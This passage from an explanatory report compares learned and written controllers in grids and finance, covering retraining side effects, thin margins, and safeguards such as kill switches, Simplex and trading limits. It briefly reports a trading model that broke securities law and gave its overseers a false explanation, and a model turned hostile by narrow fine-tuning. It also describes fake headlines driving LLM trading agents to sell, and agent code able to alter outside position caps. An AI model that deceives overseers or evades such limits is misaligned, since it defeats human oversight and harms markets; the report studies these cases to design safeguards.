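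Suppose engineers respond to the failure at 0.5 km by adjusting the network until it gives a warning there, which changes the score to 1.2*a* − 2*b*. The score at 0.5 km rises from 0.5 to 1.2, which corrects the failure they know about. But the network still gives no warning below 0.25 km, and it now gives unwanted warnings between 3 and about 3.17 km, because *a* affects the score at every distance up to 4 km. Changing the score to *a* − *b* would be a better correction. It is easy to find here because the network has only two nodes and the whole calculation is written out.

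Larger networks behave the same way, with far more numbers that each affect many situations. The repeated attempts to protect KataGo from the ring attack stopped known versions of it, but new attackers still won most games. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more surprising side effect. After the language model GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The training examples were deliberately bad, so this is not a typical repair, but it shows that narrow retraining can change behaviour in areas that nobody thought to check.

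Changes to written systems have side effects too. Cloudflare's permissions change was meant to make its database more secure and reliable, but it took down much of the company's network. Engineers could still trace how the change had spread through a query that didn't name its database, and could search for other queries with the same omission. After retraining, engineers have no comparable list of places to look. They have to repeat their tests, and a proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one. Wood and Rebera point out that systems retrained every few weeks or months may be obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing them.

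The two kinds of control therefore differ qualitatively in how well engineers can correct them. Finding and patching faults is one of the main defences against failures of written software, and a patch removed the 2003 fault for every utility that installed it. Patching a large neural network can fix the example that engineers know about but leave the underlying weakness in place or move it elsewhere. This difference disappears for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, because engineers can retrain one and then prove its important properties again. It also matters less when engineers can correct the ordinary code around the network without changing the network itself.

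## Whether learning strengthens the pressure to run with thin margins

An error that engineers cannot find or correct does less harm in a system with plenty of margin, because the system can absorb it. But margin costs money, since a power line running at half capacity earns less than a full one, and cash that a bank holds in case of a panic earns less than a loan. If learned controllers make it easier to run close to the limit, they could raise the risk of collapse even if they make no mistakes.

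### Why owners spend spare margin

Cutting margin saves the owner money immediately, while the resulting losses are rare and fall mostly on other people. Suppose a reserve costs a grid company $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a large blackout from 2% to 1%. If such a blackout costs the company $50 million and everyone else $450 million, the reserve prevents an expected loss of $5 million a year. Only $0.5 million of that is the company's own loss, so the company saves money by dropping the reserve, even though it prevents losses worth five times its cost.

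Experience is slow to show that cutting the reserve was a mistake. The company has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a large blackout if it keeps the reserve and an 82% chance if it doesn't, so a manager who cuts it will probably see ten years of savings and no harm. Rules that require margin don't help much if nobody enforces them. Before the Iberian blackout, Spanish power stations that did too little to hold the voltage down faced no economic consequence.

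### Designs tuned to expected trouble

Owners also decide where to put the margin they keep. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) showed that a design tuned to the disturbances its designer expects becomes fragile to others. One of its models is a forest on a grid of squares, where a spark burns the tree it lands on and every tree connected to it. The designer can leave squares empty as firebreaks, and aims to have as many trees as possible left after a fire. The best designs have many firebreaks where sparks usually land and large unbroken stands of trees elsewhere. These forests lose very little to ordinary fires, but a spark in an unexpected place can burn an entire stand.

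A smaller example, in the same spirit, can be solved by hand. A system faces two hazards, one of which strikes in each period. The common one has a probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. A hazard causes a loss of 1/*r*, where *r* is the protection against it, and the designer has a total protection of 1 to divide. The expected loss is

0.99/*r*₁ + 0.01/*r*₂, with *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 1.

Adding to the protection *r* against a hazard of probability *p* reduces the expected loss at the rate *p*/*r*². At the best split this rate is the same for both hazards, since otherwise the designer could reduce the loss by moving protection from one to the other. Protection should therefore be proportional to the square root of probability, which gives about 0.91 to the common hazard and 0.09 to the rare one. The expected loss is then 1.20, compared with 2 for an even split.

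If the two hazards become equally likely, the tuned design's expected loss rises to about 6.0, while the even split's stays at 2. But the tuned design remains better until the rare hazard's probability passes 9%, nine times the original estimate.

The designer's objective matters as well as the tuning. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) studied the forest model in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (this is not the Newman who studies blackouts). They found that a designer who gives extra weight to large losses makes disastrous fires much rarer. In the two-hazard example, a cautious designer might minimise the expected square of the loss, which leads to a split of about 0.82 and 0.18:

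| Design | Expected loss | Loss when the rare hazard strikes | Expected loss if the hazards become equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tuned | 1.20 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| Cautious | 1.26 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The cautious design lowers average performance by 5% and roughly halves the worst loss. Fragility is therefore an avoidable result of optimising, and it comes largely from optimising the average while ignoring how bad the worst case is.

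In the same example, an owner who pays for the protection but bears only part of the loss would choose less protection. If the total protection is *R* instead of 1, the tuned design's expected loss is 1.20/*R*. At a price of 1.20 per unit of protection, an owner who bears the whole loss would choose *R* = 1, while one who bears a tenth of it would choose about 0.32, which would roughly triple the expected loss.

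Given the same probabilities, a neural network would reach the same split as an engineer working by hand, and the result would be equally fragile. Carlson and Doyle's argument therefore supports the view that learning changes the rate of failure but not the kind, provided that learned controllers do tune more finely than people have.

### How a grid returns to its limit

Carlson and Doyle's designer chooses a fragile system, but a grid can also end up close to its limit without anyone choosing that. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, describe a simulated grid in which, over hours, lines fail at random, and overloaded lines may drop out and overload others. Over years, demand grows and engineers strengthen the lines that were involved in blackouts.

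When the grid has ample margin, blackouts are rare, so engineers upgrade little and growing demand uses up the margin. Blackouts then become more frequent and lead to upgrades that restore the margin. The grid therefore settles near its critical point.

Better control may not move the grid away from that point. If demand grows by 2% a year and each upgrade raises a line's capacity by 10%, each line needs an upgrade about every 4.8 years to keep up, so a grid of 200 lines needs about 42 upgrades a year. If only blackouts lead to upgrades, those 42 could come from 21 blackouts a year that affect two lines each, or from two that affect 21 lines each. A control system that prevents the small blackouts but adds no capacity lets demand keep rising until larger blackouts lead to the upgrades.

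Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2003) tested a version of this in *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems*. They changed the simulation so that overloaded lines could drop out only if a minimum number of lines were overloaded at once, to represent operators who can deal with a few overloads but not with many. This made small blackouts rarer but large ones more frequent.

The result points to a possible risk but is not a forecast, because real planners also add capacity when they expect demand to grow, and most grids must be able to survive the loss of any single large component. Both practices weaken the link between blackouts and upgrades. Records of North American blackouts contain more very large events than independent failures would produce, as the simulation predicts. But Carlson and Doyle's tuned designs lead to a similar pattern, so the records cannot show which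 mechanism is at work, or whether both are.

No part of the simulated grid learns. If the mechanism is real, it has operated for decades under written rules and human operators. A learned controller that handled small overloads very well would do what the operators did in the 2003 test, but more effectively.

### What learning adds

Learning can extend tuning to systems too complicated for people to tune by hand. For example, the current a power line can safely carry depends on the weather, because wind and cold air cool the wires. An operator who uses one fixed limit has to assume a hot, still day, which leaves capacity unused on most other days. A controller that predicts the wire's temperature can use that capacity hour by hour. A written formula can do some of this too, but a learned controller can do it for thousands of lines at once and use patterns that nobody has put into a formula.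 The unused capacity was wasteful, but it also protected the grid against faults unrelated to the weather.

Finer tuning also makes a system depend more on its estimates of rare events, which are hard to estimate well from data. A hazard with a 1% chance of striking in each period has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 periods of data. In the two-hazard example, a learner that put the rare hazard's probability at 0.001 instead of 0.01 would give it only 3% of the protection. The expected loss would rise only from 1.20 to 1.35, which an owner might not notice, but the loss when the rare hazard struck would triple to about 33.

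Financial crises are rare in this way, and 20 years of data from a typical OECD country will more likely than not contain none. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI may require too little collateral, the deposit a trader must put up against possible losses, and so encourage risky positions. With collateral of 5%, a trader with $1 million can hold a position of $20 million, and a 5% fall in price wipes out the deposit. If the system lowers the requirement to 4% after a long calm period, the position can grow to $25 million, and a 4% fall wipes out the deposit. A written formula based on recent price swings would make the same mistake, so here learning at most changes how often the mistake happens and how large it is.

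Learning can also reduce margins that regulators require. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect banks to use AI to find ways around the rules. Their example is the leverage ratio, which requires a bank to fund a minimum share of its exposures with its owners' money. An AI system could look for forms of borrowing, perhaps through derivatives, that carry the same risk but count for less under the rule. The bank would still meet the requirement but have less real protection. Lawyers and bankers have long searched for such gaps by hand, and AI would presumably find more of them because each search would take less work.

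Some margins could shrink without anyone deciding to reduce them. The liquidity coverage ratio requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to meet the withdrawals that regulators assume for a month of stress. A bank that expects to lose 10% of its deposits might hold $10 billion against $100 billion of them. If customers' software agents moved 20%, the reserve would cover only half of the withdrawals. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI-controlled cash management could undermine regulators' assumptions about withdrawals. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is similarly concerned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits, even if each did exactly what its owner wanted. Some banks have restricted other companies' automated access to customer accounts, which may also slow such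 movements.

### Trust earned on ordinary days

Owners will give a controller more authority if they trust it, and they usually form that trust in calm conditions. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how a firm could start an AI system on simple, repetitive tasks, which it does well, and then give it harder ones until it has a job it cannot do. They compare this with the Peter principle, a half-serious rule that organisations promote people until they reach a job beyond their ability.

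In their account, this is dangerous because the system earns trust on different tasks from those a firm depends on most. Ordinary days provide plenty of data, but every crisis has its own mechanism, partly because regulators close off the causes of the last one, so the next tends to start where they are not looking. The outcome also depends on how politicians, central bankers and rival banks react. The people involved keep some of their intentions vague, change jobs, and often don't know what they would do. No data set contains these reactions, so a system cannot learn them from data.

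This is a good argument that a strong record on ordinary days is poor evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis. It is a weaker argument that AI would do worse than people, who have not seen the next crisis either. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude only that AI will have no built-in advantage over human supervisors in this respect. The added risk therefore comes mainly from overconfidence. A firm may keep a reserve because it knows its traders have never faced a crisis, but go without one if it believes its system can handle anything.

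Regulators could make the same mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer but crises worse. They warn that a central bank watching everyday price swings might conclude that AI was making markets safer. Calm would also reduce the collateral that traders have to post, much as preventing small blackouts lets load build up in the simulated grid.

### Competition and human checks

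Danielsson and Uthemann think the usual answer to misplaced trust is not credible. That answer is a promise that a person will approve every important decision, or at least supervise the system and step in. People cannot supervise a system that acts much faster than they can think, and in a competitive market, firms that remove the human check gain an advantage over those that keep it. A human check is a form of slack because it gives a firm time to stop an error before it reaches others. Like a spare reserve, it is a daily burden on the firm that keeps it and mostly protects others.

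The check also relies on the system's own account of its decisions. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a 2024 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who instructed a language model to obey securities law and to maximise profit. When the model received private information, it traded on it illegally and then gave its overseers a false explanation. The experiment shows that a person can approve a decision on the basis of a false account, but one constructed scenario doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

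In parts of the market, competition removed human checks long before machine learning. The mostly rule-based trading programs that Min and Borch studied already acted too fast for people to step in. Learning can extend the same pressure to decisions that nobody could write as rules, such as whether to lend to a particular company or how to rebalance a pension fund. People still take part in those decisions largely because no machine could do the work. Removing them would make failures more frequent rather than different in kind, unless human judgement was the only thing that would have stopped a particular failure.

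Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, doubted in a November 2026 speech that the problem was new. As Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises it, he argued that people have always delegated decisions to agents whose interests differ from theirs. Danielsson and Uthemann would reply that a bank can threaten a trader with dismissal, but such incentives do not work on an optimisation program. Incentives do work on the managers who decide how much authority the program gets, so the reply holds only where nobody makes those managers responsible.

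### Using better predictions for safety

Better control does not have to reduce margin. Take a grid whose hourly demand forecast has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 100 MW, and whose operator holds 300 MW in reserve. If the errors follow a bell curve, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve in about one hour in 740. A learned forecast that cuts the typical error to 70 MW gives the operator a choice:

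| Reserve kept | Reserve saved | How often the forecast error exceeds the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 210 MW | 90 MW | one hour in 740 |
| 255 MW | 45 MW | one hour in 7,400 |
| 300 MW | none | one hour in 110,000 |

In the middle row, the owner takes half the saving and shortfalls still become ten times rarer. Extreme forecast errors are more common in practice than under a bell curve, so the safety gains would be smaller, but the owner would face the same choice. A controller that reroutes power well, as the entrants in the French competitions tried to do, lowers λ at any given load. The owner can keep that improvement or sell more power until λ returns to its previous level.

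The first row is also less safe than it looks, because reserves cover more than forecast errors. If a 250 MW power station fails suddenly, 300 MW of reserve can replace it but 210 MW cannot. An owner who cuts the reserve because one kind of disturbance has become smaller also gives up protection against the others. Carlson and Doyle described this fragility, and it can arise even when the forecast is entirely accurate.

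A smaller reserve therefore does not by itself show that learning has made a system less safe. One would have to compare the reserve with every disturbance it has to cover, before and after the change. The learned controller in the Indiana house is a modest example of the trade, since some of its energy saving came from making the occupants less comfortable.

The incentives described at the start favor saving over safety, because the owner receives all of the savings but only part of the benefit of safety. This is a reason to expect thin margins wherever owners are free to choose them, whatever kind of controller they use. Learning increases the amount an owner can gain by running with thin margins, or give up by not doing so.

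### How far finance has gone

These pressures matter only as far as firms have given learned systems authority over money. Breeden (2026) wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would present systemic risk (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She added that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more of both.

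Later evidence mostly supports her. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that trading firms used more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, not for fully autonomous trading. Firms found it hard to predict what such systems would do, and to test and limit them in fast-changing markets.

In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Only 105 firms answered the full set of questions. Of these, according to Business Quarter, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that even when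 firms included their plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades or start payments. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

Among the firms that answered, competition has not yet removed the human check from the decisions that matter most. The survey can't show that the check will last, and a count of firms is a poor measure of the danger to the system. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. If one of those ten gave its agents broad autonomy, the risk might change a great deal even though the percentage of firms doing so would barely move.

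The same survey suggests that firms keep little slack in their choice of suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the most important AI systems, and Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts for these systems. Only 24% said they understood such systems in depth, according to 凤凰网. Lewis Silkin notes that firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one, so most lacked the margin that a tested alternative provides. Firms that rent ordinary software from a dominant supplier often lack one too, so these findings are not evidence that learning is the cause.

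According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited in November 2026, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. That month's Bank of England *Financial Stability Report* (2026) expressed more concern about the technology itself than Breeden's letter had. It pointed to recent incidents in which people had struggled to control single agents and groups of agents, and to closer links between firms that share technologies and suppliers.

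In her June speech to central bankers, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The Bank of England suggested in July that firms may begin to rely on AI systems directly for trading and investment decisions if those systems start to beat older models in tests. Those tests would mostly cover ordinary days, so firms could give a system that authority before anyone had seen how it behaved in a crisis.

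## Whether the same safeguards stop both kinds of failure

A system given too much authority too early does less harm if something outside it can stop it. Engineers already have several ways to stop automatic systems, most of them older than machine learning. The practical test of whether learned controllers fail in a new way is whether these methods also stop them.

### Limits that ignore how a controller decides

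Markets still use three safeguards from rule-based trading. An exchange can pause all trading in a contract, as one did for five seconds in 2010. A broker can enforce a hard limit, such as a maximum position, that stays fixed whatever the trading program does. A kill switch cancels a program's orders and prevents new ones. Some of these safeguards are compulsory, as Wang and Saxena explain in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. An EU rule, RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

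None of these safeguards depends on how the program reached its decision. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the idea as a product:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average size of the harm.

Under these assumptions, the middle term is the chance that the system carries out a faulty decision. If an outside check blocks nine faulty decisions in ten, the expected loss falls by 90%, just as it would if the controller made a tenth as many errors. Engineers who cannot repair a neural network can therefore use such a check to reduce the expected loss.

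How quickly a safeguard acts also matters. Knight Capital's faulty orders in 2012 cost it an average of roughly $10 million a minute. If the losses built up at a steady rate, a kill switch that worked within five minutes would have limited them to around $50 million. Srivastava and Sah get $74 million for a similar halt, but their figure depends on an assumed probability. A legal duty to have limits does not guarantee that they work. Rule 15c3-5 already required limits at the time, and Knight became the first firm to face enforcement action under it.

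### The Simplex switching rule

Refusing an order leaves a trader's position unchanged, but refusing a car's steering command leaves the car moving. For machines like this, engineers use a design called Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the rule:

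1. Engineers define the admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint.
2. They work out which of these are recoverable. From a recoverable state, the simple controller can keep the system in recoverable states indefinitely.
3. At each time step, a decision module examines the current state and the action the complex controller proposes.
4. If another step could take the system outside the recoverable states, the simple controller takes over.

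Designers often handle the last step by shrinking the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long each time step is. The module switches when the state leaves the smaller region.

A car moving at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop if its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the module checks ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel 1.0 metre before the next check and speed up enough to need 10.6 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the simple controller when the obstacle is less than about 11.6 metres away. This calculation requires no information about the complex controller except the worst it can do in a tenth of a second.

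The simple controller does not need to handle the whole journey. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

Several tests suggest that Simplex works with learned controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies it to a path-following controller trained to imitate examples, and reports that the system stayed safe despite deliberately introduced faults. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. This design provably prevented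 collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

In the original design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back and to retrain the neural controller on the kind of action that caused the takeover. The switching mechanism remains to catch any new errors that retraining causes.

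### A safe state and a way to measure distance from it

Simplex requires a known set of recoverable states, which depends on conditions. On ice, the car in the example might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared and need 20 metres to stop. If engineers assume dry roads, the system switches to the simple controller too late on ice, and if they assume ice, it switches far too often on dry roads. Jäger and colleagues try to avoid this choice by calculating the safe region from current conditions during operation.

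The module also needs a reliable measurement of how close the danger is. If the sensor overstates the distance by 2 metres, it reads 12 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away. The module then leaves the complex controller in charge, and a tenth of a second later the car can no longer stop in time. This is a serious problem for self-driving cars, because the measurement often comes from a neural network. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the 2018 death in Arizona. In each, the automated system failed to detect something in the vehicle's path or ignored it, so a safety switch that received the same output would not have intervened.

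Their solution is a second detector that uses laser measurements and a geometric method whose limits they could analyse. It does not identify objects, since a car has to avoid an obstacle whatever it is. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the approach with a guarantee that the detector always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the laser. If *a* is 0.005 and *b* is zero, the detector finds every 10-centimetre obstacle within 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 50 km/h, ignoring reaction time, so that becomes its speed limit. The guarantee also assumes that data always arrive on time and intact.

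Other road users make the distance harder to judge. The safety check in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time. If that vehicle also has a learned controller and reacts to the first vehicle's movements, this assumption may be least accurate when the two are close.

### Four hundred agents and a fake headline

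Wang and Saxena tested safeguards on three language models that trade shares: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each model owned 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. It received 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

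With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought.

All three models also sold everything when given a copy of the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000. Luna was more cautious about a false 2013 tweet reporting explosions at the White House, and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini often recognised the tweet as a known hoax when Barack Obama was named in it, but sold in 96% of cases when his name was replaced with "the President". Gemini's caution apparently came from remembering the event, which would not help against a new hoax.

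Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one asset worth $100 and filled it with up to 800 agents that copied these decisions. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Value traders bought when the price was below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar of difference. If others sell steadily, the price therefore settles where

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

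A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. A program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes should lower the price by about $9.20. In the simulation, it fell by 9.2%, about as much as in 2010.

The fake headline alone lowered the price by only 0.1%. But it reached about 93% of the 400 DeepSeek agents, which then sold about 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second. By the same formula, the price should have fallen by about $5.80. It fell by 9.6% on average, probably because each agent sold its 300 shares in a single order and volatility increased the effect of each order. With 400 agents, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run for all three models.

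400 DeepSeek agents also deepened a crash that the larger selling program had started, from a 9.2% fall to 17.3%, by selling as they lost money. Luna's agents did not deepen it, because they ignored prices.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the market. The simulated market resembles that for a thinly traded stock, and in one five times deeper, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is only about 1% of the accounts that AI agents were trading at the broker Robinhood in September 2026, according to the company, but the 1,500 agents would all have to own the same stock and respond alike. When each agent decided at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 caused one in 97%.

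### Why the exchange pause never started

US exchanges pause trading under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Wang and Saxena ran the main test 300 times with this rule, using 200 or 400 agents, and trading never paused.

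The agents sold too slowly to trigger the limit, which is set 5% below the average price over the past five minutes. Suppose the price holds at $100, then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. By the end, the five-minute average is $96.80, so the limit is $91.96, just below the price. If the same fall took one minute, the price would reach the limit after about 40 seconds.

Learning did not cause this gap. The exchange monitors only prices, so fixed rules that sold the same shares over the same four minutes would not trigger a pause either. Trading did pause an average of twice per run in the crash that began elsewhere, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened that crash to 12.9%.

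Controls at the agents' end worked better. The automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. The hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A third control let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

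| Control | Fake headline | 120,000-share sale | Crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

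The halt and the hard limits together prevented the headline crash and the extra damage in the other two cases. Both are written rules based on prices and positions, not on what the agent has read. By the practical test, then, these failures are not a new kind, even though the exchange's existing pause missed the headline crash. The halt worked partly because it was far more sensitive than that pause. It triggered on an unusually large fall within a minute, which in this market was only about 20 cents, compared with the exchange's 5%.

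The simulation probably makes these controls look more effective than they would be in practice. Every agent had them, whereas real firms would adopt them separately. The value traders also knew the asset's true worth and never stopped buying, unlike many firms that traded in 2010.

Few designers seem to include such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described a halt independent of the language model. Code was public for seven of the designs, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that cannot send real orders, so commercial products may be better protected.

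### Stop-loss rules as the comparison

A stop-loss is a written rule that sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. Wang and Saxena did not test a market in which every trader followed such a rule, though it is the natural comparison for agents that sell when prices fall. They did add a 3% stop-loss to their language-model agents. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half, because the first sales pushed it low enough to trigger more.

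Some of these runs nearly isolate the effect of the stop-loss rule. Luna's agents never traded without a headline, so in the crash that began elsewhere, only the stop-loss could have made them sell. That crash turned into a collapse in every run with all three models. Turning on the automatic halt did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. Without a stop-loss, DeepSeek's agents caused a fall of 17.3% in the same crash, so the simple written rule was much more destructive than the language model.

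However, a stop-loss would not have started the headline crash, because a 0.1% fall is too small to trigger the 3% stop-loss. The language models added a new trigger by reacting to text, but other automated systems had reacted to text long before language models could trade. When those systems traded on the 2013 tweet, about $136 billion of market value was erased within minutes.

The hard limit and the stop-loss used the same 3% threshold, but the hard limit stopped the agent from trading, while the stop-loss made it sell.

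### Stopping a whole market

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as an idea to explore, not a proposal. The Bank of England is studying it through simulations with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

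BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes simulations in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project's aims include finding out what makes the agents behave alike, comparing them with agents that follow simple rules, and testing interventions. Wang and Saxena's experiment and the earlier one by Ross and colleagues both lack a comparison with rule-following agents. BIS launched the project in June 2026 and has not yet announced any results.

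A kill switch can interrupt services people depend on. The simulated halt often started when nothing was wrong. With 400 Gemini agents, it did so 2.4 times in an average calm hour. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the agents could not trade for up to 24 minutes of that hour. A less sensitive setting reduced the average to 1.5 halts. A switch that stopped only AI agents could also remove buyers, since Gemini's agents bought as prices fell in some runs.

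Missing ten minutes of trading is usually a nuisance for an investor, but if AI agents ran payments, a kill switch could leave people unable to buy food. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was when robotaxis stalled in San Francisco. A kill switch for such a service needs a backup that can take over, as in Simplex. Breeden suggests options for banks hit by a cyberattack, such as a completely separate backup system, or an arrangement for one bank to provide another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks planned in 2022. These arrangements could also make a kill switch safer to use.

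Some systems have no safe state to switch to. A power grid cannot pause while engineers look for a fault, because supply has to match demand all the time. In the Iberian blackout, generators disconnected, which spread the failure. Other systems may have a fallback that works only if they switch to it early enough. In the earlier example, a car 8 metres from the obstacle can no longer stop in time, so switching to the fallback would not prevent the collision, even if the switch worked perfectly.

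### When every action is permitted

The headline crash also exposed a weakness in limits that apply to one trader at a time. Each agent sold 300 shares it owned, which broke no credit limit or position cap. The damage came from hundreds of agents selling within four minutes. Srivastava and Sah's formula doesn't cover this case, because they assume that harm occurs only when a system carries out a faulty decision.

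A limit on the agents' combined rate of selling could help. If together they could sell no more than 200 shares a second, the 112,000 shares would take a little over nine minutes to sell and the price would fall by about $2.50, according to the simple formula. But someone would have to see all the orders and have the power to delay them. A broker could do this only for its own customers.

Simplex has a similar difficulty because the number of combined states grows very quickly. If one machine has 100 states, ten such machines have 100¹⁰ combinations. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) avoids checking every combination by giving each component a contract that states what it guarantees if the others keep their guarantees. In a market, each broker might guarantee a maximum rate of selling. This works only if the brokers keep to their limits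 and someone has chosen limits that are safe when added together.

Limits on orders would also miss slow errors that can be seen only by comparing firms. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium suggested in June that supervisors should ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain AI systems, not only whether each firm can use them safely. They also favoured exercises in which several firms practise handling a failure together.

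The controller must also be unable to change the outside limits, which is hard to ensure for an LLM agent that can run programs. In two of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena examined, code written by the language model ran on the user's computer without isolation. Such code might be able to alter a position cap stored on the same computer, even though the cap is outside the language model.
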